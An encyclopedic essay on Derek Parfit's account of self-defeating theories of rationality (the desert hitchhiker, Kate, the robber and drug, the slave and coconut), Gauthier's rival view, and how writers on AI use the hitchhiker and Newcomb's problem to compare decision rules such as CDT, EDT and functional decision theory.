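# Parfit on self-defeating theories of rationality, and what his argument means for AI decision theory

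## How a theory of rationality can be self-defeating

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British philosopher who worked mainly on ethics, rationality and personal identity. Part One of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is about self-defeating theories. Roughly, a theory about how to act is self-defeating when people who follow it, or try to, do worse by its own standard than they would have done otherwise. Parfit thought that objecting to a theory on this ground sometimes succeeds and sometimes shows nothing, though the objection looks very strong because it doesn't rely on any rival theory. He spends much of Part One working out when it succeeds. One of his examples, about a driver whose car breaks down in a desert, has since become a standard problem in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, and is also used by people who work on how AI systems should make decisions.

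### The Self-interest Theory

Parfit begins with the Self-interest Theory, or S, which philosophers also call rational egoism. Its central claim is that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim: that his own life go as well as possible for him. An ultimate aim is one that a person has for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Parfit adds two claims about acts, which he labels S2 and S3:

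- S2: What each person has most reason to do is whatever would be best for himself.
- S3: A person acts irrationally if he does something that he believes will be worse for himself.

S2 depends on the facts, while S3 depends on what the person believes. Someone who drinks from a poisoned well because he thinks the water is clean does what he had most reason not to do, but he does not act irrationally. For risky choices, S uses expected benefit, which is the sum of the possible benefits minus the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If an act has a nine in ten chance of a benefit B and a one in ten chance of a loss twice as large, its expected benefit is 9/10 × B − 1/10 × 2B, or seven-tenths of B.

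S leaves open what makes a life go well. It might be happiness, the fulfilment of desires, or a list of goods such as knowledge and liberty. S also does not require selfishness in the everyday sense, since a man who loves his family is often better off when he helps them. Parfit calls a person who lives by S "never self-denying". Such a person may act from love, habit, or curiosity, but he never does what he believes will be worse for himself.

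Parfit calls a theory *indirectly individually self-defeating* when a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives him achieves them worse on the whole. He applies this definition to particular people over particular periods, so S might be self-defeating for one person but not another.

Sometimes people who try to follow S do worse for themselves simply because they are incompetent. For example, a thief steals whenever he believes that nobody will catch him, but he is often wrong and would have done better to be honest. Parfit sets these cases aside because he thinks the fault lies in the thief and not in S, and he denies that S is too difficult to follow. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a long review of the book, was less sure. Most of us find it hard to know what will be best for us, beyond the obvious. Some moral code might guide people to their own good more reliably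 than their own judgement does, but they might be psychologically unable to believe this when it mattered. That worry seems fair, but it is about human limitations, and the desert case would still arise if people had none.

Parfit focuses on a person who makes no mistakes. Each of this person's acts is the best for him of those available, yet being never self-denying is still worse for him than having some other disposition (a standing tendency to act in a certain way). As Chappell (2021) points out in *Parfit's Ethics*, this can happen because a disposition has effects besides the acts it produces. It can change a person's emotions, his options, and how other people treat him.

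Parfit's example of the effect on emotions is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She believes that whatever makes her happiest is best for her. Because she cares so much about her books, she finds her work rewarding, but she also works until she collapses and is depressed for a while afterwards. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But she would reliably do so only if she cared much less about the books, and then her work would bore her and she would be less happy than she is now. So Kate is better off with a desire that sometimes makes her act against her own interests.

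### The driver in the desert

In the other example, a man is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a ride home. He cannot pay on the spot, so he promises to pay when they arrive. Parfit supposes that the man is *transparent*, meaning that he cannot deceive others about his intentions, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Parfit also supposes that the man knows he is never self-denying.

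Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, because he will already have had the ride. He knows that he never does what will be worse for him, and so that he would break the promise. Because he cannot lie convincingly, the stranger knows this too and drives off, and the man spends the night in the desert. In many later versions, he dies there. If he had been trustworthy, disposed to keep promises even when doing so would be worse for him, the stranger would have driven him home.

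Suppose, using numbers that are not Parfit's, that getting home tonight is worth $1,000 to the traveller and the reward is $400. A trustworthy traveller comes out $600 ahead, and a never self-denying one gets nothing. The traveller would do best by getting the ride without paying, but that would take a successful lie. Parfit grants elsewhere in the chapter that it may be best to seem trustworthy without being so, which is why he has to assume transparency. A weaker assumption would also work. If the stranger judges promises correctly with probability *p*, a trustworthy traveller can expect 600*p* dollars and an untrustworthy one 1,000(1 − *p*), so trustworthiness does better when *p* is above 62.5%.

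The traveller never chooses badly by the standard of S. Chappell makes the general point that being disposed always to take the best available option can leave a person with worse options to choose from.

An obvious objection is that the traveller could simply decide to keep his promise. This decision would be good for him, so even a never self-denying person should make it, and the stranger would then believe him. Parfit replies that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The traveller knows that paying will be worse for him when the time comes, and that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. If he does manage to decide, he must believe that he will not remain never self-denying. If we also assume that he would believe this only if it were true, then he can make the decision only if he will in fact change. It would still be worse for him to stay as he was.

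### Ways of getting home

One way to escape the problem is *precommitment*, which means acting now to remove a later option or make it less attractive, so that one will later do what one now wants to do. The traveller might hand over his watch, which is worth more to him than the reward, on the understanding that he gets it back when he pays. Once home, he would pay out of self-interest, and the stranger could see that he would. The traveller would not need to change his character or his way of choosing. But precommitment needs a device that both people can rely on, and Parfit's case has none, since Parfit stipulates that paying would be worse for the traveller.

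The traveller could instead change his disposition, which is the escape Parfit discusses. Parfit notes that people do change their motives, by forming habits, changing their work, reading certain books or having children. Chappell imagines a pill that would make the traveller always keep his promises. He would take it for selfish reasons, and it would stop him being an egoist. On this approach S remains the correct theory and paying at the end is still irrational, but the traveller pays because it was rational to become the sort of person who would. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

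The remaining possibility is that paying is not irrational, and that the traveller was using the wrong rule of choice. The right rule would let him go on caring only about his own life and still have him pay when he gets home. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed such a rule in *Functional Decision Theory* and discussed Parfit's case in arguing for it. A traveller who had swallowed Chappell's pill and one who followed this kind of rule might behave identically in the desert and at home, but they would disagree about whether paying was rational.

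The two best-known decision theories do not help. Under causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities must reflect what the act would bring about, not merely what it would indicate. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent chooses the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, writes that an option's merit under EDT depends on its evidential connections to possible outcomes, so an act can score well just by being a sign of something good.

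CDT and EDT often disagree, but under either one the traveller will not pay once he is home, as an online entry on the case, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, explains. With CDT, he reasons that nothing he does now can put him back in the desert, so paying would cost him money and bring no benefit. With EDT, he considers what paying would be evidence of, and a man who pays his debts is more likely to have got a ride. But he can already see that he is home, so paying would give him no further good news about that and would still cost him the money. Whichever rule he follows, he can foresee this reasoning in the desert, so he cannot honestly say that he will pay.

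Neither rule mentions self-interest, and the problem can arise without it. Imagine a traveller who wants all his money to go to famine relief and must be home by morning to send it. Once home, he would reason that the starving need the $400 more than the stranger who drove him does. If he were transparent, the stranger would have foreseen this and not driven him home. The problem comes from choosing each act by its expected results at the time of acting, whatever results one cares about.

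### Does S fail in its own terms?

Parfit holds that, under the self-interest theory (S), being never self-denying should count as the supremely rational disposition. Yet the man with this disposition is left stranded in the desert, which can make S seem to condemn itself.

Parfit answers by distinguishing two kinds of aim. Every theory of rationality gives people the *formal* aim of being rational, but theories differ in the *substantive* aims they give. The substantive aim S gives is a life that goes as well as possible. On S, a supremely rational disposition is worth having only if it is part of such a life or a means to one, and for the traveller it is neither. S2 also applies to acts that change one's own motives, so the traveller has most reason to make himself trustworthy if he can. If he knows this and does nothing, he is irrational according to S3.

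Parfit therefore denies that S "fails in its own terms". The night in the desert is a bad result by the standard of S, but it does not come from the man's acting as S requires or having a disposition that S requires. Parfit compares S to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, this is no criticism of the doctor.

The comparison works less well for people who cannot change their dispositions or their beliefs about rationality. Some may never be able to, and someone already stranded in the desert at midnight has little time to try. For them, believing S is simply bad. Parfit thinks that even this would not count against S. He asks the reader to imagine that Satan knows which theory of rationality is the best one and ensures that anyone who believes it does badly by its standard. Satan's interference would not make the theory any less correct.

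Adams thought that Parfit had been too lenient with S. He pointed out that S is strictly a set of statements about what is rational, some of them about dispositions, and not a set of instructions. It implies that the traveller is most rational when he has the disposition *and* is trying to get rid of it. If he tries and fails, his acts and his disposition are as rational as S allows, yet he does worse than he would if he were less rational. Why does that not show that S fails as a theory of rationality? Adams suspected Parfit would say that only the consequences of the acts a theory commends can count against it, and he replied that this claim ought to be controversial.

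A defender of S could avoid part of this objection by dropping the claim that being never self-denying is supremely rational. S would then apply only to acts, not to the disposition. But anyone who always acts as S3 requires will be never self-denying, and the defender would have to say that S leaves open whether it is rational to be that way.

A different complaint is that, under S, some people cannot avoid acting irrationally. It is irrational for the traveller not to change if he can, but if he does change, he will later pay, which is also irrational by S3. Parfit accepts this implication but denies that it is an objection. *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?* (*Dialogue*, 1996) argues that each of his responses is inadequate.

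### Theories that recommend disbelief

Perhaps the traveller cannot become trustworthy while he still believes that paying would be irrational. If so, S implies that he should try to stop believing this. That would be hard, since people can seldom change a belief just because it would be useful to do so. Parfit suggests hypnotists, who would also have to make their clients forget the visit. If everyone were in this position, S would be *self-effacing*, meaning that according to S everyone should try to believe some other theory. If they all succeeded, nobody would believe S any more.

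Parfit argues that a self-effacing theory, one that tells people to believe some other theory, may still be true. The self-interest theory (S) is about what to do, and false beliefs, including false beliefs about rationality, can be in a person's interests. If everyone followed S and so came to believe another theory, each would have made his own life go better, which is all that S aims at. Parfit sees no reason to assume that the best theory would recommend belief in itself, though he thinks it natural to hope so, since the truth about rationality would otherwise be "depressingly convoluted".

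Chappell argues for the same conclusion about moral theories. Any sane moral theory requires people to avert disaster when the stakes are high enough. If an evil demon threatened to cause such a disaster unless everyone abandoned the theory, the theory would require them to abandon it. So every sane moral theory, including the correct one, could be self-effacing in some circumstances. Chappell adds that a moral theory's truth does not depend on which circumstances we are actually in, so a theory that is self-effacing is no more objectionable than one that only could have been.

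The argument is hard to reject if moral truths do not depend on us, but Parfit acknowledged that some people think they do. On some views, morality is a social product, and a moral theory is acceptable only if everyone ought to accept it and publicly acknowledge it. A self-effacing theory could not meet this requirement. Parfit left open which view of morality is right.

### The parallel verdict on moral theories

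Parfit makes nearly the same defence of consequentialism, the family of moral theories whose one ultimate aim is for outcomes to be as good as possible. He thinks the world would probably go worse if everyone were a "pure do-gooder", always disposed to do whatever would make the outcome best. Much happiness comes from loving particular people and wanting to do one's work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on such desires. People who want somebody dead also find it easy to believe that his death would be for the best, so a strong disposition not to kill is safer. But consequentialism implies that people should not become pure do-gooders if this would make things worse, so Parfit concludes that the theory does not fail in its own terms either.

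Parfit moves the choice back a step, from acts to dispositions. In *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2008), Wiland argues that this does not reliably help, because whatever can stop people from achieving a theory's aims when they try to do the acts it recommends can also stop them when they try to adopt the dispositions it recommends. He thinks the problem lies in the nature of choosing itself, and that it matters little whether people are choosing an act or a disposition.

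Wiland's point seems right about some cases. A man who sets out to love his children because loving parents produce better outcomes may well do it badly. The point has less force in the desert case, where the obstacle is what the stranger can see in the traveller's face. If the traveller has really become trustworthy, it does not matter that he did so for gain. Still, Wiland's point raises doubts about the condition "if he can", on which Parfit's defence of both theories relies. Jonathan Dancy, who wrote the chapter on indirectly self-defeating theories in *Reading Parfit* (1997), made an objection closer to Adams's. He argued that consequentialism in a sense both recommends certain acts and says that we should not do them, which no ethical theory can do.

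### When everyone follows the theory

In all these cases, the harm comes from a disposition. A theory is *directly* self-defeating when the harm comes from people successfully doing what the theory says. S can be directly self-defeating for a group, but not for one person alone, because S recommends the series of acts that makes his life go as well as possible. Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, they will cause the aims it gives each of them to be worse achieved than if no one had followed it.

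The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two people separately about a joint crime, and neither's choice can affect the other's. Their sentences depend on who confesses:

| | The other confesses | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **You confess** | 10 years each | You go free, the other gets 12 years |
| **You stay silent** | You get 12 years, the other goes free | 2 years each |

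Whatever the other prisoner does, confessing saves you two years. The same is true for him. So if you both follow the self-interest theory (S), you both confess, and you each serve ten years instead of the two you would have served if you had both stayed silent.

Parfit does not count this against S. Each prisoner has done the best he could for himself, and the harm to him comes from the other's confession. S is a theory of individual rationality, and it does not imply that things will go well when everybody follows it. Adams accepts this part of the argument and compares S to an investment adviser, whose advice may not work out as well for a client if everyone else is taking it.

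Parfit judges common-sense morality more harshly than S. He means the ordinary view that each of us should give some priority to people such as our own children, friends and patients. Suppose that two parents cannot communicate, and each can save either his own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. If both give priority to their own, both children suffer the greater harm. Each parent has followed common-sense morality, but the aim it gives him, that his own child not be harmed, is worse achieved than if both had saved the other's child. Parfit holds that common-sense morality lacks the defence available to S here, because on most views a morality is a collective code about how we should all act. He concludes that it needs revising for such cases. Adams denied that Parfit had shown common-sense morality to be self-defeating, and also denied that being self-defeating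 would mean it failed in its own terms.

Parfit does reject S, but for other reasons, which he develops later in the book. His main reason is that caring about other people, or about some achievement, can be just as rational as caring about oneself, even when one knows that one will be worse off for it.

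## Can it be rational to make oneself act irrationally?

On Parfit's view, the traveller in the desert acts rationally when he makes himself trustworthy and irrationally when he later pays. Many people find this hard to accept because they think it can't be irrational to act on a disposition he had good reason to acquire.

### The robber and the drug

Parfit answers with a case he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and bargaining. As Gregory Kavka notes in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Schelling had pointed out that someone trying to deter another person can gain from being irrational, having fewer options, or knowing less.

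In Parfit's example, a robber breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. He orders the owner to open the safe and hand over his gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the owner's children, one by one. If the owner complies, the robber still has a reason to kill the whole family, because they could describe his car to the police, but if the owner refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he means it. The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, reels about the room, and tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats cannot influence him in this state, and he is unlikely to note down a number plate, so the robber's only option is to flee.

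On any plausible theory, it was rational for the owner to take the drug, since this was the best way to reduce the risk that the whole family would die. But what he does under its influence is irrational. He might hurt himself or his children, though this risk is small because he has no gun. So S is not defective just because it sometimes implies that people should make themselves act irrationally, since any plausible theory will sometimes imply this.

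Parfit uses the case to reject a general principle:

- G1: If it would be rational for someone to cause himself to have a motive, and irrational for him to cause himself to lose it, then it cannot be irrational for him to act on it.

While the robber is in the house, it would be irrational for the owner to bring himself back to his senses. Both conditions in G1 therefore hold, yet his acts are irrational. The case also helps answer the complaint that, under S, some people cannot avoid acting irrationally. The owner cannot avoid it either, whatever the correct theory is, because he would be acting irrationally if he didn't take the drug, and he acts irrationally once he has taken it.

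The drugged man is a strange example, though, because he has lost control of himself, while the traveller who pays his debt is calm and knows what he is doing.

### Kate's defence

Kate, the writer who works until she collapses, is more like the traveller. Because she accepts S, she believes that she acts irrationally whenever she overworks, and she overworks voluntarily. But Parfit thinks she can deny that *she* is irrational, because she is acting on a desire that it would be irrational for her to lose. The desire makes her work rewarding, which outweighs the exhaustion it causes.

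One might object that Kate could go on caring about her books as much as ever and still stop work early tonight. Parfit's reply depends on whether psychological determinism is true, that is, whether our desires and dispositions always cause our acts. If it is true, Kate would stop early only if she cared less about her books, which would be worse for her. If it is false, she could sometimes stop by an act of will, but this would be very hard, and the way to make it easier would again be to care less. Parfit concedes that in this second case she would be irrational to keep working, but "only in a very weak sense".

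Its weakness must depend on how hard she finds it to stop. But we can still separate whether an act is rational from whether the person is, and the rest of Parfit's argument depends on this distinction.

### Useful beliefs about promises

Some philosophers have hoped to draw a stronger conclusion from cases like the traveller's. Suppose that the members of a group each promise to make some sacrifice, provided that the others promise too. Each gains more when the others keep their promises than he loses by keeping his own. The group will exclude anyone they know to be never self-denying. If everyone were transparent, perhaps because of a cheap and accurate lie detector, each person would do better to become trustworthy.

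If people could become trustworthy only by believing that it is rational to keep costly promises, S would imply that they should try to believe this. Parfit wants to refute the argument that the belief is therefore correct. If the argument worked, it would show that doing one's duty can be rational even when one knows that one will be worse off. That would do much to solve what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the profoundest problem of Ethics", the conflict between duty and self-interest.

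Parfit's reply, which he owed to the philosopher Shelly Kagan, is a dilemma. If S is true, the new belief is false, because S implies that keeping such promises is irrational. If S is false, its implications about which beliefs we should adopt give the new belief no support. A false theory of rationality might imply that we should make ourselves believe that the Earth is flat, but this would be no evidence that the Earth is flat.

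The dilemma seems to me decisive against this form of the argument, but it did not convince some people Parfit knew. For them he added a counterexample about threats.

### The slave and the coconut

Suppose someone says he will do X unless you do Y. Parfit calls this a warning if doing X would be worse for you but not for him, and a threat if it would be worse for you both. A *threat-fulfiller* always carries out his threats, and a *threat-ignorer* always ignores the threats of others, even when this is worse for him. If everyone else were transparent and never self-denying, a threat-fulfiller could demand the largest share of whatever people produced together. He could even enslave them by threatening to destroy everyone, including himself. The defence is to become a threat-ignorer, since nobody gains by threatening someone who will obviously ignore the threat.

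In an appendix, Parfit contrasts these dispositions with trustworthiness. If everyone becomes trustworthy, everyone gains. A threat-fulfiller gains only at someone else's expense, and a threat-ignorer merely avoids a loss. Parfit thinks this explains why people regard only trustworthiness as a moral requirement.

In Parfit's example "My Slavery", two transparent people live on a desert island. One has become a threat-fulfiller, and he forces the other to work for him by threatening to explode a bomb that could blow up the island. The slave cannot escape by killing his master, because the bomb will go off unless the master regularly dials a secret number. But he can free himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. Parfit assumes that, to do this, the slave must make himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. There is a small risk that the master will threaten him anyway,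 but he will almost certainly gain his freedom, so S implies that he should make the change, and when he does, he becomes free.

Then the master has a memory lapse. He wants a coconut the other man has just picked and repeats his old threat. The former slave acts on his new belief and refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

Parfit holds that the refusal was irrational, because the man knew that it would be disastrous for him and better for nobody. The man himself need not have been irrational, since he acted on a belief that it had been rational to acquire. But the belief was false. Parfit therefore rejects a second principle:

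- G2: If someone would be rational to get himself to believe that a certain act of his is rational, then that act really is rational.

The argument about promises seems to need G2, so it fails as well.

A defender of the argument might say that the belief was useful only until the master made his threat, after which S implied that the man should drop it. Perhaps, then, a belief about rationality is correct for as long as S supports having it. Parfit answers in an endnote that the same is true of the belief that it is rational to keep promises. This belief gets a person into useful agreements, but once the others have done their part and he would gain by breaking his word, S implies that he should drop it too.

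### Gauthier's alternative

Parfit's main opponent was David Gauthier, a philosopher who tried to derive morality from rational self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested both crops together. But the farmer whose crop ripens first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. If he judges each act only by its consequences from then on, he will not help in return. The neighbour foresees this and does not help him, so each harvests alone.

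Parfit thinks the farmer may have reason to make himself someone who would irrationally return the help. Gauthier thinks the farmer is mistaken about his reasons. On his view, if a person's reasons come from the aim that his life go as well as possible, acting on them successfully should not leave him worse off by that standard.

Gauthier's solution was to apply the standard to dispositions instead of acts. On his view, a disposition is rational if having it gives the person the best expected results, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. Both the farmer who returns the help and the traveller who pays would then be acting rationally. Functional decision theory also implies that it is rational for the traveller to pay.

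Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, an essay that appeared in 2001, argues against this view at length. The two philosophers disagree about less than one might expect. Both S and Gauthier's view imply that people should try to acquire advantageous dispositions, and the dispute is only about whether the resulting acts are rational. Parfit's first difficulty for Gauthier is that a disposition can be good for someone at one time and bad for him at another. Gauthier must therefore say *when* it has to be good. His earliest answer was:

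- (A) If we acquired a disposition because we reasonably believed that this would make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it.

This implies that the former slave is rational to refuse the coconut and be blown up. Gauthier accepted this at one time, but he later moved to a different version:

- (B) If we have reason to believe that we made our lives go better by acquiring a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

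(B) handles the original story, because once the man hears the threat, he no longer has reason to believe that becoming a threat-ignorer was good for him. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the disposition has already saved the man's life, perhaps by leading him to refuse an order that would have killed him. Acquiring it was then good for him on the whole, even if he dies today, and (B) implies that he should still refuse. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. This answers the objection that death is no great loss to someone who would otherwise be a slave again. It would now be irrational for the man to keep his disposition if he could lose it, and Parfit sees no reason why it should be rational to act on it and die merely because it once did him good.

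To avoid this, Gauthier could turn to a version that considers only the present:

- (C) If we have reason to believe that, in having a disposition, we are making our lives go better, it is rational to act on it.

(C) no longer implies that the man should refuse, since being a threat-ignorer has become disastrous for him. But (C) doesn't support Gauthier's conclusion that it is always rational to keep our agreements. Trustworthiness helps people while they are negotiating, but when the time comes to do their part, they might do better to lose it just long enough to break the promise, if they can do so secretly. The traveller is in this position once he is home, because his trustworthiness has already got him the ride.

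Gauthier might argue that a trustworthy person is unable to drop his disposition, and so cannot be irrational for acting on it. Parfit replies that this would equally excuse a man who could not bring himself to hand over the coconut. The strength of a disposition may protect someone from certain kinds of criticism, but it does not make his act rational.

Parfit also returns to the robbery. Gauthier had objected that the owner's crazy behaviour was rational on anyone's view, because it usefully convinced the robber that threats were pointless. Parfit now supposes that the robber sees the owner take the drug and already knows what it does. The owner beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and these acts achieve nothing. On Gauthier's view they are still rational, because they come from a state that it is in the owner's interests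 to be in. Like Parfit, I find this hard to believe. Gauthier replied that "rationality" was a technical term in their dispute, but Parfit said he had been using the word in its ordinary sense, and that merely stipulating a meaning would make Gauthier's view trivial.

Gauthier also argued that we would do better if we accepted his view than if we accepted S. Parfit doubts this, and thinks that even if it were true, it would show only that Gauthier's view was useful. Gauthier himself had agreed that if a demon rewarded people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, those beliefs could still be false. In Parfit's example, the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie.

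### Intending to retaliate

Gauthier had also defended his view by discussing nuclear deterrence. A country's best protection may be a sincere intention to retaliate if an enemy attacks, even though retaliation would then achieve nothing. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form this intention, it is rational to carry it out.

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, disagreed. He argued that it can be rational to form the intention to retaliate but irrational to retaliate, because these are different acts, done at different times, and should be judged separately. Gauthier thought this inconsistent, because someone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot reject the acts it requires. Lewis replied that two opposed judgements are consistent if they are about different things. Parfit adds that the policy can succeed without the act, because nobody retaliates if the intention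 deters the attack.

Lewis suggested a better argument on Gauthier's behalf in a footnote. An intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so someone who makes himself intend to retaliate must also give himself a desire that retaliating would fulfil. This seems to make retaliating rational. Lewis answered that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would fulfil one desire without serving the person's desires as a whole. He also thought the paradox had nothing to do with nuclear deterrence as the United States actually practised it.

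### Promises without threats

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about deterrence. In *Assure and Threaten* he holds that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if one still expects to be better off than if one had never made it. The farmer passes this test because he does better by exchanging help than by harvesting alone. The traveller also passes, because he is better off paying for his ride than going without it.

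Threats usually fail the test. Gauthier imagines two farmers who share a lane. The first wants to stop helping with its upkeep, and the second threatens to let it fall apart if he does. If the threat fails, carrying it out would leave the second farmer without a usable lane, and he would rather maintain it alone. Carrying out the threat would therefore be irrational, and if he is rational and knows this, he cannot sincerely make it.

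The test also rules out some promises that look worth making. In Gauthier's example, a farmer's life is at level 5 if he gets no help. If he gets help and returns it, he has an 80% chance of level 8 and a 20% chance of level 0. His expected level is then 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so he would like to promise to return the help. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise would leave him at 0, below the 5 he would have had without promising, so he would not keep it. His neighbour gets 10 if they help each other, 9 if neither helps, and 0 if he helps and gets nothing back. If the farmer will return the help only when he is lucky, the neighbour can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping, so he does better to refuse and get 9.

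Gauthier tries to recover some of these cases by applying the test to whole policies. A firm might rationally retaliate against a competitor's price cuts, even at a loss, if it does better with a general policy of retaliating than without one. But he thinks no policy can make it rational to carry out an "apocalyptic" threat, one whose failure would do the agent more harm than the policy's benefits could ever make up for.

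Parfit finished his essay in 1994 and says it does not take Gauthier's most recent work into account. Still, his changed island story seems to count against the revised view. If being a threat-ignorer once saved the man's life, he has done better with that policy than without it, even if he now dies over a coconut.

Gauthier also applies his account to Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next day that would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to be paid. Kavka thought you could not form this intention, because you know you will have no good reason to drink. Gauthier thinks drinking is rational, because you would still be better off than if you had never formed the intention. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, objects that Gauthier has not ruled out rational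 irrationality, since it may be rational to intend to drink the toxin and irrational to drink it.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, doubts that the revised theory secures even promises. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer would do best to form a new intention to leave without helping in return. The farmer's desires have not changed, and Gauthier still judges intentions by how well they serve the agent's desires, so his theory would favour the new intention. The neighbour can foresee this and will not help. Gauthier had suggested to MacIntosh that an agent whose commitments lapsed in this way would not be deliberating in the most advantageous way. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks this shows what is wrong with Gauthier's description of the most advantageous way to deliberate. His objection is close to Parfit's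 objection to (C).

MacIntosh also thinks that Gauthier draws too sharp a line between promises and threats. People who keep a promise that is against their interests give up an advantage at the time, just as people who carry out a threat do, though the loss may be much smaller. And refusing to make threats can be disastrous if a threat would probably have prevented an attack.

His own solution is that people in these situations should change what they want. If the farmer comes to care more about keeping his word than about saving himself a week's work, returning the help will best fulfil his desires. Parfit could agree that the farmer has reason to change in this way. Whether returning the help would still be irrational under S depends on what makes a life go well. It may still be worse for the farmer if only happiness counts, but it may not be if the fulfilment of his desires counts. Parfit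 says the same about Kate's long hours.

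## The hitchhiker as a test for AI decision procedures

Parfit and Gauthier were arguing about people, but writers on AI have used the desert case to ask what rule of choice a machine should follow. They usually discuss it alongside Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already studied you, and she put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that you would take only box B. She is right about 99% of the people who take both boxes and 99% of the people who take only box B. Nothing you do now will change what is in the boxes.

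EDT treats an act as evidence, so it recommends taking only box B (one-boxing), because people who do that nearly always get the million. CDT counts only an act's effects, so it recommends taking both boxes (two-boxing), because the million is either there or it isn't, and either way, taking both gets you $1,000 more.

Parfit's traveller is in a similar position, since the driver gives or withholds a large benefit depending on what the traveller seems likely to do. R. Eric Barnes drew this comparison in a 1997 article, "Rationality, Dispositions, and the Newcomb Paradox", to explain why some people are tempted to call one-boxing rational. He thought that the ideal strategy was to acquire a disposition to take only box B, but that actually taking only box B was never rational. Parfit says much the same about the traveller's payment.

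Barnes (1997) did not think the two cases were identical, however. In *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, he points out that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for what she expects them to do, while Parfit's driver judges the disposition the traveller has now. A traveller might sincerely intend to pay when the driver looks at him and lose the intention later. Barnes argues that people who accept the ordinary theory of rationality can exploit this by managing their own weakness of will, and so do significantly better in such cases than followers of Gauthier. But he grants that it is easy to turn such a case into a Newcomb problem by having the driver predict what the traveller will do in town instead of judging what he now intends. Writers on AI generally have in mind a driver who predicts.

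### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retold the case in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. The online entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes his version. The traveller is running out of water and will die if the driver leaves him. Both are perfectly selfish and perfectly rational by the standards of game theory. The driver, Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, wants $100 from a cash machine when they reach town. The traveller promises to pay, but Ekman sees that he is lying and drives off.

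Parfit had concluded that the traveller should make himself trustworthy if he can, but that paying would still be irrational. Yudkowsky drew a different lesson by considering an AI that could rewrite its own code. If it used CDT and expected to meet problems like this one, he argued, it would soon modify itself to use something else. CDT would then be of little use to the AI's designers, who would want a rule that the AI had no reason to replace. An earlier post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, makes the same argument about Newcomb's problem and adds that access to its own source code gives an agent an easy way to precommit.

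The desert case has an advantage over Newcomb's problem here. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes that the driver has understandable reasons for what he does, unlike Omega, the superhuman predictor who usually fills the boxes in LessWrong discussions of Newcomb's problem.

### Changing the rule or changing the goals

In 2010 another LessWrong post, *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, suggested that evolution had already solved this problem in humans. In its version, Omega rescues people from the desert only if it predicts that they will later give it one cent, so everyone it rescues pays. The post compares natural selection to Omega. Parents who did not make great sacrifices to care for their children left few descendants, so people alive now are inclined to make such sacrifices. On this account, our feeling that we simply ought to do certain things comes from a decision rule that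 natural selection preserved.

The first commenter replied that evolution could have changed what we want instead of our decision rule. If people dislike breaking promises and are bad at lying, the traveller pays because breaking his word would feel worse than losing the money. Ordinary decision theory can explain this choice. MacIntosh proposed a similar solution for Gauthier's farmer.

The commenter's explanation seems at least as good for human beings. An AI designer could also apply it by giving a system a strong aversion to breaking promises. But this works only if a promise has been made, and in the post's version the traveller and Omega never speak. Omega acts only on its prediction. To cover such cases, the designer would have to anticipate every kind of situation in which others might act on a prediction of what the system will do, and give it a suitable desire for each.

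Making the system unselfish would not be enough, as the example of the traveller who wanted his money to go to famine relief showed. An AI that cared only about vaccinating people would also withhold a haulier's fee once the vaccines had arrived, and a haulier who foresaw this would not deliver them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore use dollars in their examples to stand for whatever the agent values.

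### What is different about an AI

Parfit had to stipulate that the traveller could not deceive anyone, but something like this could actually be true of software. Another party with a copy of an AI's code can run it in a simulated town and see whether the AI pays, even if the code is too complicated to understand.

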